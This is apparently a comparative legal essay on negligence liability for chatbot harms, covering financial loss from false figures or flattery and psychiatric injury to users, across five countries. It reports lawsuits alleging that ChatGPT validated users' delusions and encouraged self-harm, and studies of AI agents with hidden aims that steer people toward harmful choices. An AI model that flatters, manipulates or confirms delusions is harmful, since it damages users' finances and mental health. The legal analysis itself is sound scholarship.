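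McLennan Ross' *Supreme Court of Canada Revisits Pure Economic Loss* lists three established exceptions in Canada: negligent misrepresentation or performance of a service, the supply of shoddy goods or buildings, and some losses that follow from damage to another person's property. The franchisees relied on the first. The majority asked what Maple Leaf had undertaken to do, and for whom. It found that Maple Leaf had undertaken to supply safe meat to protect the health of the people who would eat it, and that this undertaking did not extend to the franchisees' profits. An AI company that advertises a "safe" assistant may be in a similar position, because safety does not obviously include a good return on savings.

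German law starts from the same position because section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* does not list money as such among the interests it protects. In one case, a mechanical digger cut a power cable, leaving a business without electricity for 32 minutes and 1,385 employees unable to work. The BGH, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, refused to make the digger's owner pay those employees' wages. German courts protect an established business as a separate right, but only against interference directed at the business itself, and the cable also supplied other customers.

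Section 823(2) also allows a claim where the defendant has broken a statute intended to protect people like the claimant. The owner of the idle business tried this too, citing building regulations about cables, but the court held that those regulations were not intended to protect electricity customers' profits.

French law does not generally exclude claims for purely financial loss, because the duty to repair damage in articles 1240 and 1241 of the Civil Code covers it. In a 1970 case comparable to *Spartan Steel*, a French court made a contractor that had damaged a gas main pay for the resulting shutdown of a factory. An investor's claim can still fail because French judges limit liability in other ways. The damage must be certain and must follow directly from the fault, and a claimant who has a contract with the defendant must normally sue under it.

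### Negligent misstatement

In most of these legal systems, the investor's best argument is that the chatbot gave careless information. English law has recognised such claims since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was about to spend money on behalf of a client, Easipower, and asked through its own bank whether Easipower was financially sound. Easipower's bankers gave a favourable reply "without responsibility". Easipower then collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who gives careless information can owe a duty to a person who loses only money by relying on it, but the agency lost its case because the bankers had expressly refused responsibility.

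The duty depends on a special relationship, usually one in which the speaker has assumed responsibility for what they say. Pinsent Masons report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement applied this requirement to economic harm from AI. The test is objective and depends on what the defendant's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person. A surveyor who values a house for a fee has assumed responsibility, but a stockbroker who recommends a share to a fellow dinner guest has not.

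The claimant's reliance must also be reasonable, and English courts do not always accept that relying on a website is. In *Patchett v Swimming Pool & Allied Trades Association* (2009), a couple hired a pool installer after reading on a trade association's website that its members were vetted and that a guarantee scheme protected customers. The installer became insolvent. It was not a full member, and the scheme did not cover the job. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the association owed the couple no duty of care, partly because the website advised readers to obtain an information pack and the couple had not done so. A platform could make a similar argument if its chatbot told users to read a company's accounts before investing.

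Even when there is a duty, it may not cover the whole loss. Judges decide what it covers by asking what the advice was for, as in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), one of the two judgments behind the UK Supreme Court's six questions. Auditors wrongly told a building society that it could use an accounting method that would smooth out changes in the value of certain financial contracts. The society bought many of these contracts and, when the mistake came to light, had to close them early at a cost of over £32 million. The court found that the advice was meant to tell the society whether it could safely hold the contracts under the rules on capital, and that the loss arose from that risk. The auditors were therefore liable, but only for half the loss, because the society had also been careless.

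The same approach would divide the investor's losses by their cause. Suppose the chatbot overstates the turbine company's profit tenfold, and the platform has taken responsibility only for the accuracy of the chatbot's figures. If the company runs out of cash, the loss is closely connected with the false figure. If a storm wrecks the company's only turbine, the investor would have lost the money even if the figure had been right, so the platform will probably not have to pay. A platform that undertakes to advise on whether to invest at all takes on more of the risk, because its advice is meant to guide the whole decision.

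In the United States, section 5 of the *Restatement* covers false information that someone carelessly supplies, in the course of business, for the guidance of others. Liability extends only to the person or limited group whom the supplier means to guide, and to transactions of the kind the supplier means to influence. *Daniel v Dow Jones* (1987) shows how narrow this liability can be. A subscriber to a computerised news service lost money by trading on a report about a Canadian oil company. The report did not make clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. The New York judge dismissed the claim, comparing the subscriber to an ordinary buyer of a newspaper. A court could fairly distinguish a chatbot case, because software that answers one person's question about their own savings is giving something more like personal advice.

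### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

The first known decision on a chatbot's negligent misstatement was about an air fare. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

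In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and resulting loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers based the duty on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was only part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another.

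He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The decision contains two ten-dollar adding mistakes, one in the price Moffatt paid and one in the reduced fares. The difference should have been C$670.88.) The loss was purely economic, but Moffatt could still recover it because Canadian law has an established exception for negligent misrepresentation.

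*Moffatt* helps the investor, but its force is limited. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada's defence was weak, because it gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. The customer also had an easier case than the investor. An airline knows its own refund policy and can easily make its chatbot state it correctly, while the investor's chatbot was discussing another company's uncertain prospects. It is more reasonable to trust an airline about its fares than to put £40,000 into a venture on a chatbot's word. Wong, in the *Counsel* article on chatbots, notes that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty it found. An English court would probably want a fuller explanation.

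### Who makes a chatbot's statements

The Taskforce considers that a business may be responsible for a chatbot it presents as speaking on its behalf, which would probably lead to the same result as *Moffatt*. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that a business cannot avoid responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information. According to A&O Shearman, however, the developer of the underlying model or application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to users.

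In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a couple opened a health food shop after receiving over-optimistic profit forecasts from a franchise company. The shop and the franchise company both failed, so the couple sued the company's managing director, whose expertise had informed the forecasts. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the director had not dealt with them personally or given them reason to think that he was accepting personal responsibility. A developer whose model is offered under another company's brand is in much the same position, especially if customers do not know which model they are using.

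The reasoning works less well for companies that offer their own general-purpose assistants directly to the public. Such a company develops and deploys the assistant under its own name, but it can truthfully say that it has not reviewed the answers and does not vouch for them. Under the Taskforce's approach, this makes it less likely that the company has made or adopted a statement. An airline could therefore be liable for a wrong answer about a fare, while the provider of a far more widely used assistant could avoid liability for a wrong answer about someone's life savings.

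Wong offers an argument against that result. If a company markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", its purpose is arguably to provide a service comparable to a human secretary's, and the company's duty would cover information and advice up to that standard. The company chose the description and profits from the trust it creates. A contract between the user and the company would not rule out this duty, since English law often recognises a duty in tort alongside a contractual one.

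However, the comparison with a secretary only partly helps the investor. A secretary who copies the wrong profit from a set of accounts has done the job badly. But a secretary is not an investment adviser, and few people would expect a secretary's employer to be responsible for an opinion on tidal power. Wong's argument is therefore much stronger for the false figure than for the praise. It would be stronger still if the company advertised help with personal finance or charged for a premium version that included it.

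The provider of a general assistant may also be liable for its own statements about the product. A&O Shearman note that even a provider that disclaims its chatbot's answers may make implied statements about the tool's development, testing or accuracy. The firm also notes that, according to the Taskforce's statement, a developer that issues updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A developer that patched its chatbot to stop it inventing company profits could therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that did nothing. A&O Shearman think the danger of leaving a known fault unrepaired will usually outweigh this incentive not to issue updates.

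Judges can decide whether someone was careless without treating the chatbot as a careless person. Slaughter and May explain that the Taskforce would look at the human decisions that allowed the false answer, such as those about design, testing and deployment. This makes carelessness easier to identify, but a claim still needs a special relationship because the law generally excludes claims for purely financial loss, whether the cause is bad software design or careless driving of a mechanical shovel.

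### Disclaimers and terms of service

Chatbot providers commonly warn that answers may be wrong and that users should check anything important. Such a warning can show that the company never assumed responsibility, as in *Hedley Byrne*, or make reliance unreasonable. It can also reduce the award. A&O Shearman give ignoring a warning as an example of conduct that may count as contributory negligence, meaning the claimant's own share of the blame. Enyo Law add that judges are less likely to blame a non-commercial user than a business.

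A general warning should not settle every case. Wong observes that it would be odd if someone who charges for detailed legal or medical advice could eliminate the duty with a general disclaimer. It would be equally odd to let the chatbot's claims alone determine the duty, because users can trick a model into claiming almost any expertise. Wong expects the courts to consider all the representations in light of their purpose. A small grey line saying "AI can make mistakes" would then count for less if the chatbot had spent three weeks assuring the investor that its analysis was sound.

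English law also controls unfair disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor inspected a house for a lender, which passed the report to the buyer with a disclaimer. The surveyor had missed an unsupported chimney, which later collapsed. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable, given that the buyer had paid for the report, could not readily afford another, and was buying at the cheaper end of the market, while the surveyor could insure against mistakes. Parliament has since moved the rules for consumers into a separate statute, but these considerations are still sensible.

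Under these considerations, a court could easily find the same warning unfair in a paid investment app and fair in a free general assistant. A subscriber to the app resembles the house buyer. A user of the free assistant has paid nothing, and professional advice on an investment of £40,000 would cost a small fraction of that sum. The surveyor also had a simple task limited to one house, while a general chatbot answers questions on every subject.

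Other countries have different rules on excluding liability. French law does not let people exclude liability in tort in advance, and French consumer rules prohibit standard terms that take away a consumer's right to compensation for a breach of contract. German law does not let a business use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. American courts are more willing to enforce such terms between adults. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a libel case, a Georgia judge decided that a reader could not reasonably take ChatGPT's false account of a radio host as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy. A judge who accepted that reasoning would probably also doubt that an investor could reasonably rely on an unchecked profit figure.

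### The investor's £40,000 in five countries

Suppose an investment platform offers a chatbot in its own name as a guide for beginners. In one version, the chatbot tells an investor that a turbine company made a profit of £800,000, when the real figure was £80,000. The investor puts in £40,000, and the company runs out of cash. In the other version, the chatbot gets every fact right but spends weeks praising the company and the investor's instincts.

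| Country | False profit figure | Praise alone |
|---|---|---|
| England | A good claim, subject to the scope of the duty | Only if the platform undertook to advise |
| United States | Possible, but the user's contract may block it | Very unlikely |
| Canada | A good claim on the reasoning in *Moffatt* | Only if the platform undertook to advise |
| Germany | Possible if a court finds a contract to inform | Unlikely without intent |
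| France | A good claim, probably for part of the loss | Arguable, but hard to prove |

In England, the investor could argue that a platform which offers guidance to beginners has assumed responsibility for getting basic figures right. Damages would start at the full £40,000, less anything left in the venture. If a judge took off a quarter because the investor never opened the published accounts, the award would be £30,000. The Taskforce evidently considered such losses, since its draft used the example of a wrong price prediction that leads to a loss-making trade, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The investor would have an even stronger claim if the turbine company ran the chatbot itself and sold the investor its shares, because under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 the company would have to prove that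 it had reasonable grounds to believe the figure.

Losses that follow a chatbot's praise are harder to recover because the praise may contain nothing inaccurate. English negligence law covers bad advice as well as false facts, so a platform that undertook to recommend suitable investments could be liable for steering a beginner with modest savings into one risky company. But a platform that only promised information, or a company that offers an agreeable general assistant, has not undertaken to protect the user from a poor decision. A Canadian court would probably reason similarly, because Supreme Court of Canada judges tied liability in *Maple Leaf* to what the defendant had undertaken to do.

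In the United States, the investor would have to show that section 5 covers the false figure and that the contract with the platform does not exclude the claim. The *Restatement* also allows clients to bring negligence claims against professionals, so the investor might argue that the platform acted as a financial adviser. A claim based on the praise would almost certainly fail, since the praise contains no false information.

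A German case, BGH (1979), had very similar facts. A woman lent DM 130,000 to a hotel owner after a broker showed her a notice from the owner's bank describing him as a competent businessman with several other properties. The notice did not mention that those properties were already heavily mortgaged, and three days before she paid, the bank had demanded repayment of its own loans to him. She lost all the money. The court held that the bank had a contract with her to give correct information, although they had never dealt directly. It was enough that the bank knew a definable group of potential lenders would rely on the notice for an important financial decision.

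Haufe confirms that German courts usually base liability for wrong information on a contractual relationship of this kind, and that in an earlier line of cases they found one even when nobody had intended to make a contract. Basing liability on contract allows the courts to avoid the closed list in section 823(1). A platform that invites beginners to ask about particular companies could well satisfy the test. However, the woman recovered only DM 32,500, a quarter of what she had lost, because she had ignored warnings from her own bank and her tax accountant. The same proportion would give the investor £10,000.

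In Germany, a chatbot's praise would rarely be enough for liability unless it came with a false or misleadingly incomplete account. Under the Civil Code, a person who gives advice or a recommendation is liable for the consequences only if a contract, a tort or another statute makes them so. German courts do not readily find a contract to advise. Allen & Overy's *German Federal Supreme Court rules on mis-selling claim against direct bank* explains that a bank that only carries out customers' orders generally has no such contract. The bank may still be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the customer was getting negligent advice from someone else. This could matter to a trading app that lets customers connect an outside chatbot, though the investor would have to prove what the app's operator knew.

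The French investor would not need a special relationship, but would probably recover only part of the money. In 2010 France's highest civil court held that shareholders who had bought or kept shares because of misleading company information had lost a chance to invest elsewhere or to sell, not the whole value of their shares. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that knowing the correct profit would have put the investor off, the award would be about £24,000. A claim based on praise alone also has its best prospects in France, because a judge there could in principle find it careless to design a beginners' guide that flatters people into risky investments. The investor would still have to prove that the praise made a difference, and the lost chance might be small.

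The investor's claims are weaker almost everywhere if the chatbot is a general assistant that carries a clear warning. In England and Canada, the investor would struggle to show that the provider had assumed responsibility, and in Germany, that the provider had agreed to supply reliable information about investments.

### Experiments on financial choices

Experiments suggest that encouragement can have a substantial effect on people's decisions, at least in the short term, which makes the legal difference between encouragement and false facts more important. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to discuss financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering the person towards an option that was worse for them, and one had the same aim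 plus a set of psychological tactics.

In the financial scenarios, which involved hypothetical choices, 35.8% of people who talked to the neutral agent moved towards harmful options. The figure was 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim and 59.6% for the agent that also had explicit tactics. The tactics therefore had no detectable additional effect, which suggests that searching a chat log for known tricks could miss manipulation. More than half of the people who moved towards harmful options after talking to a manipulative agent might have done so anyway, so the statistics alone would not prove an individual's case on the balance of probabilities.

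*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025) examined advice that was poor but not deliberately manipulative. In a laboratory, 64 people discussed investments with chatbots. Participants trusted an extroverted chatbot more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice. The sample was small and the investments were not real. Still, the result is directly relevant to reasonable reliance, because judges tend to assume that people who take some care can tell good advice from bad.

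*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,200 people took an online quiz that paid a bonus for correct answers. During the quiz, either a person or an AI model tried to persuade them to choose right or wrong answers. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who were paid bonuses when they succeeded. When it argued for wrong answers, the quiz-takers scored lower and earned less. These losses were real but tiny, and missing a quiz bonus is far less serious than losing one's savings.

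The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues (2026) included simulated investment decisions, so they too measured choices in an experiment rather than real financial losses. No ethics committee would let researchers persuade participants into losing £40,000, so evidence of losses on that scale will have to come from complaints, court cases and company records. These sources have no control group for estimating what users would have done without the chatbot.

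## Psychiatric injury to the user

The deluded user has lost as much money as the investor, but has also been ill. If a court accepts the illness as damage, the user does not need the special relationship that *Hedley Byrne* requires. The claim therefore depends on how ill a person has to be, and on whether courts can apply judge-made rules for accidents to an illness that develops over months of conversation.

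### How courts came to compensate mental injury

Courts at first refused such claims altogether. In *Victorian Railways Commissioners v Coultas* (1888), a level-crossing keeper let a couple's buggy onto the line as a train was coming. The train just missed them, but Mary Coultas became ill from the fright. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the Australian colonies, held that damage from sudden terror was too remote without a physical injury, and feared that allowing such claims would open a wide field for imaginary ones. New York's highest court reached the same result in *Mitchell v Rochester Railway* (1896), after horses pulling a tram almost ran down a pregnant woman, who then miscarried. UBC Wiki's *Negligent infliction of mental injury* quotes a 1910 Canadian judgment that dismissed mental injury as "a product of the imagination".

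English courts came to allow claims for psychiatric injury in stages. In *Dulieu v White* (1901), the court accepted that a pregnant barmaid could sue after a horse-drawn van crashed into her pub, because she had feared for her own safety. Later judgments allowed claims by some people who had feared for others. By 1970 the courts required claimants to have a recognised psychiatric illness, as they still do.

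Judges have never been fully comfortable with these claims. In *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), a Court of Appeal case about stress at work, Lady Justice Hale described the sceptics' view that psychiatric illness is easy to fake and that sufferers should pull themselves together. But the court accepted the account of doctors and lawyers who had seen such illness disable people more than many physical injuries do. Some scholars wanted the law to treat mental and physical injury alike, while Jane Stapleton argued for abolishing claims for psychiatric illness because the rules limiting them were so artificial.

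In *White v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1998), Lord Steyn also worried that the prospect of compensation might slow a claimant's recovery, that many more people might sue, and that a driver might face enormous liability for a moment's inattention. Some of these concerns are weaker for chatbots. A chat log often records how the user's thinking changed, which makes an illness harder to invent afterwards, and a company's fault is more than momentary if it keeps a flattering model on sale for months. But there could be far more claimants than after any road accident. It may also be harder to tell illness from error, since many healthy people believe strange theories.

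### What counts as a mental injury

In England, the claimant needs expert evidence of a recognised psychiatric illness. Experts generally use the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*. Both include delusional disorder but not "AI psychosis", so a doctor would have to fit the user's symptoms to an established diagnosis. The American manual requires delusions to last at least a month for delusional disorder, but a shorter episode may count as brief psychotic disorder, which would also satisfy an English court.

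In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada dropped the requirement for a diagnosis. Mr Saadati was driving a tractor-trailer in 2005 when another driver hit it, in the second of five accidents he had. He had no evident physical injury, and he did not prove that this accident had caused a recognised illness. But his friends and family testified that he had become sullen and moody, and the trial judge awarded him C$100,000. British Columbia's Court of Appeal overturned the award for lack of expert evidence, and the Supreme Court restored it.

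McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness* explains that the court saw the old requirement to prove such an illness as unequal treatment, because people with physical injuries don't have to show that their injury has a particular label. The claimant must instead prove a disturbance that is "serious and prolonged" and goes beyond the ordinary upsets of life. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada confirms psychiatric diagnosis not required* notes that judges may still weigh the lack of a diagnosis against the other evidence, and that defendants may call their own experts.

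The Canadian test still excludes a lot of emotional upset. In *Bothwell v London Health Sciences Centre* (2023), a hospital gave a patient the wrong drug after surgery, and he remained angry and frustrated about it. Ontario's Court of Appeal considered how badly and for how long the upset had impaired his thinking and daily activities, and what treatment he had sought. It concluded that he had not suffered a mental injury.

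German courts treat a mental disturbance as an injury to health under section 823(1) of the Civil Code only if it amounts to an illness, but they do not require physical injury. A claimant who meets this test can recover money for suffering as well as for financial loss. French courts have no equivalent threshold and compensate moral harm, which includes distress, on the same conditions as financial loss.

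American states differ widely. A few, including Georgia and Florida, still require some physical impact in many cases. Others require the claimant to have been in the "zone of danger", close enough to risk immediate bodily harm. Section 47 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allows recovery for serious emotional harm, without requiring a diagnosis, if the defendant's carelessness either put the claimant in immediate physical danger and that danger caused the harm, or occurred in a type of activity or relationship where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. The usual examples of the second are a hospital that wrongly tells a family that a patient has died and an undertaker who mishandles a body. California, where many of the claims against OpenAI are, similarly requires a duty that the defendant took on, that the law imposes, or that arises from a relationship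 between the parties.

### The accident model

*Page v Smith* (1995) shaped much of English law on mental injury to primary victims, the people directly involved in an event. Mr Page had long suffered from chronic fatigue syndrome and was recovering from a bad attack when another driver turned across his path in July 1987, causing a minor crash. Nobody suffered a bodily injury, but Page said the accident had made his condition permanent. The House of Lords restored his award of £162,153 by three to two. The Independent's *Driver liable for fatigue illness after accident* (1995) reports the majority's reasoning that a careless driver should foresee some injury to the other people in a crash, whether physical or psychiatric, and is liable for either. Page therefore did not have to show that psychiatric illness in particular was foreseeable. Lord Keith, who dissented, would have required him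 to show this, judged by the accident's likely effect on a person of normal fortitude.

The rule depends on foreseeable physical danger, and a person typing to an AI at home is normally in none. The danger need not come from a single accident. In *Donachie v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester* (2004), a police officer had to return repeatedly to a suspect's car because a tracking device kept failing. The stress made him ill, and he won his claim, but it still rested on a risk of physical injury because he could have been attacked at any moment.

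A user might try to rely on *Page* if a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or going without food, since bodily injury would then be foreseeable. But the House of Lords has been reluctant to extend the rule. In *Rothwell*, the asbestos case, a worker named Grieves developed clinical depression after learning that his lungs showed signs of exposure. Although he had a diagnosis and his employer had exposed him to a physical hazard, he lost because his illness came from fear of a disease he had not developed, and his employer had no reason to foresee that the news would make a person of ordinary fortitude ill.

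### What living users allege

The people suing OpenAI describe illnesses that grew out of long conversations. One of them is Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for him in California, sets out his allegations. He had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025. When the conversation moved on to his own ideas about numbers, ChatGPT called them revolutionary, named them "chronoarithmics", and told him they could break the encryption that protects global payments. He spent more than 300 hours chatting over 21 days, forgot to eat, withdrew from his family, and wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

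Brooks says that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT told him that he was "not even remotely crazy". On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing "some sort of mania", and ChatGPT assured him that he was not. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which said the chance that it was real was close to zero. He alleges that the episode had by then damaged his career, finances and relationships, and that a member of OpenAI's support staff wrote to him that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

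Brooks's account shows how much the threshold could matter. In medicine, a delusion is a belief held firmly despite contrary evidence. A company could argue that someone who abandons a belief when a second chatbot contradicts it was deceived, not ill. In England, that argument would succeed unless a doctor diagnosed a disorder. In Canada, where Brooks lives, judges would look at the lost sleep, missed meals and isolation rather than at a diagnosis, but the company could argue that a few weeks of disturbance was not prolonged.

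Other claimants allege more clearly medical harm:

- Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin alleges that ChatGPT's constant affirmation led to manic episodes and delusions for which he spent more than 60 days in hospital, according to Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*.
- Darian DeCruise, a student, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a prophet. The OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) reports that he attributes his psychosis and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder to it.
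- A Californian who already had bipolar disorder alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says both suffered psychosis after months of manipulation and are now recovering. It alleges that ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with someone who had died, and Works' wish for a reliable source of information.

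OpenAI called the situations in the November 2025 suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks's suit joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026, and the lawyers for Hill and Works expect those suits to join it too. Most of these claimants rely heavily on product liability, but they also plead negligence, so the courts may have to decide what duty a chatbot company has to protect a user's mental health.

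### The comparison with stress at work

English law already compensates some illnesses that develop slowly and without an accident. In *Sutherland v Hatton*, four employees had won damages after stress at work made them ill, and their employers appealed. The Court of Appeal held that the special restrictions on psychiatric claims do not apply to an employee made ill by the work itself. The main question is whether "this kind of harm to this particular employee was reasonably foreseeable". It does not matter whether a person of ordinary fortitude would have coped, because the employer knows who the employee is.

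Three of the four employers won, mostly because they had received too little warning. Mrs Hatton, a French teacher, had never told her school that work was making her ill, and had blamed one long absence on her son's illness. Mrs Jones, an administrator, kept her award of £157,541. Her personnel officer had admitted that the job was a gamble because it needed two or three people. Mrs Jones had also sent her employer a five-page complaint that began with her health, and her manager diverted the extra help meant for her. The House of Lords later ruled for Mr Barber, one of the losing employees, because his school should have acted once he had spoken to senior staff about his health. But the Law Gazette's *Occupational stress* reports that in 2005 the Court of Appeal restated the value of its guidance.

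The Court of Appeal's approach to employees also covers other people who have a contract with the defendant and whose identity the defendant knows in advance, such as a solicitor's clients. In *McLoughlin v Grovers* (2001), the court allowed a man to pursue a claim that his solicitors' careless defence had led to a wrongful conviction and a psychiatric illness. A subscriber to a chatbot also has a contract with a company that knows who its customers are. Someone using a free app might argue that their relationship with the company is close enough to a contract, since the court accepted that some tort claims could succeed on that basis.

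A chatbot company may be better placed than an employer to notice that someone is becoming ill. Lady Justice Hale stressed that employers know little about what goes on in their employees' minds, and that employees often hide their difficulties. A chatbot user may describe those difficulties to the chatbot, as Brooks says he did. The chatbot's own words also make the user worse, whereas in most claims about stress at work, the employee alleges that the employer failed to step in.

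The company would reply that no human read the messages. That may not be a sufficient defence, because the test includes what a defendant ought to have known. Brooks's complaint cites an independent analysis that ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that label messages) on one long conversation. The classifiers flagged more than 80% of ChatGPT's replies for excessive validation and more than 85% for unwavering agreement. If a company can find such patterns cheaply, a judge might expect it to look. But the Court of Appeal refused to make every employer set up a system for detecting stress, and said that any such obligation should come from regulations. It also worried about employers prying into private lives. That worry has less force for a company whose software already processes every message, though many users would object to staff reading their conversations.

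Many otherwise strong claims fail because the injury was not foreseeable. In a 2015 case described by Employment Law Worldview, the retailer B&Q accepted that a store manager was ill and that his work had caused the illness, but he lost on foreseeability. A user who seemed cheerful and busy in every chat, and never mentioned poor sleep or worried relatives, could easily lose for the same reason.

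Even a company that should have noticed need only take reasonable steps. An employer that offers confidential counselling will rarely be in breach of its duty, and a chatbot company would say the same of recommending a helpline. But the Court of Appeal made an exception for employers who place totally unreasonable demands on someone who is clearly at risk. A chatbot that displays a helpline number and then keeps confirming the delusion seems closer to that exception. The court also held that an employer need not dismiss a willing employee for their own good. A chatbot company could argue that it likewise need not lock out an adult who wants to keep chatting. This is a fair argument against closing accounts, but not against making the chatbot stop agreeing, because that would not deprive the user of a livelihood.

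The comparison is weakest on the duty. Courts take an employer's duty for granted after more than a century of cases, but no English court has yet held that a chatbot provider owes a similar one. Users can also close the app more easily than workers can give up their wages. That difference matters less once a user has become ill, because someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a world-changing secret is in no state to judge whether to stop.

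### The deluded user in five countries

Suppose the deluded user pays for a companion app that its maker advertises as good for mental wellbeing. After two months, the user tells the chatbot that they can no longer sleep and that their sister is worried. The chatbot replies that great minds need little rest. A month later, a doctor diagnoses the user with delusional disorder.

| Country | Mental harm required | Main obstacle after that |
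|---|---|---|
| England | A recognised psychiatric illness | Establishing the duty, and that illness in this user was foreseeable |
| United States | Usually serious emotional harm; some states also require impact or danger | Persuading a court that the relationship creates a duty |
| Canada | A serious and prolonged disturbance | Foreseeability in a person of ordinary fortitude |
| Germany | A pathological disturbance | Proving that the company breached a duty of safety |
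| France | Any certain harm, including distress | Proving fault and a direct causal link |

The diagnosis meets the requirement in every row, except for the extra conditions in some American states. In England, the advertising helps establish a duty concerning mental health, and the message about sleep and the sister makes illness foreseeable. The same user would have a weaker case against a general assistant that mostly helps people write emails, at least until the warning. In the United States, a wellbeing app fits section 47 reasonably well, because bad advice to a person in distress is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. A state that requires physical impact would probably reject the negligence claim however ill the user became.

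In Canada, the difficulty comes from *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), in which a man developed major depression after seeing a dead fly in a bottle of drinking water. The Supreme Court accepted that he had suffered damage, but he lost because he had not shown that a person of ordinary fortitude would have fallen ill. An AI company could make the same argument about users who become deluded, since millions of people receive flattering answers and stay well. Brooks states in his own complaint that the harm is greatest among people already at risk, such as those prone to psychosis. But the court added in *Mustapha* that judges need not apply the test strictly if the defendant knew of the claimant's particular sensitivity. The user's message about sleep could therefore be decisive in Canada too, if the court treats the company as knowing what users type.

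German courts are more favourable to claimants who are unusually vulnerable to psychiatric illness. A defendant normally cannot avoid liability by arguing that a healthier person would not have become ill, although courts make exceptions for reactions grossly out of proportion to a trivial incident and for illnesses that stem from a desire for compensation. In France, a diagnosis is useful evidence, but the claim does not require one.

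### How a diagnosis changes the financial loss

Once the illness counts as damage, the user can claim the £30,000 in lost wages as consequential loss without showing that the company took responsibility for the user's finances. The investor does have to show something of that kind, even if a chatbot encouraged both of them in the same words.

The user is less certain to recover the £10,000 spent on the delusion, say on patent lawyers and laboratory equipment. If the company objected that the user had chosen to buy these things, the user could answer that the illness had taken away the judgement needed to choose. English courts already accept that an injury can leave people unable to manage money, and regularly award brain-injured claimants the cost of a professional to do it for them. Compensating the user for purchases that a delusion caused, minus the resale value of the equipment, would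 be a modest step further.

However, the timing of the spending would matter. If the user spent £4,000 in the first month and the doctor dates the start of the disorder to the second month, only the remaining £6,000 can result from the illness. The first £4,000 is pure economic loss, so for that amount the user is in the same position as the investor.

For the same reason, the investor cannot recover the £40,000 by showing that losing it caused a depressive illness. The investor may have a claim for the illness, though a court may well find the illness too remote. But the illness did not cause the loss of the savings, so that loss remains purely economic.

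A claimant with a recognised illness may still not be fully compensated. In *Saadati*, the trial judge awarded nothing for past loss of income. Under *Sutherland v Hatton*, a defendant pays only for its share of an illness with several causes, if a court can sensibly divide it. A judge who attributed 60% of the disorder to the chatbot and the rest to a divorce might award £18,000 for a disorder valued at £30,000. Courts also reduce damages for the chance that the claimant would have fallen ill anyway. The trial judge in *Page* multiplied the teacher's annual loss by six instead of ten, partly because his health might have ended his career without the crash.

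Claimants in the American suits seek compensation for both financial loss and psychological harm. Brooks asks for compensation for his economic losses and his pain and suffering, punitive damages, and the return of his subscription fees. Hannah Madden, another November 2025 claimant, alleges a psychological break and financial ruin, according to Tech Justice Law. If a court accepted the financial loss but not the psychological injury, her position would be much closer to the investor's.

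### Evidence on psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking

The best-known figures are estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025, which Brooks's complaint repeats. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

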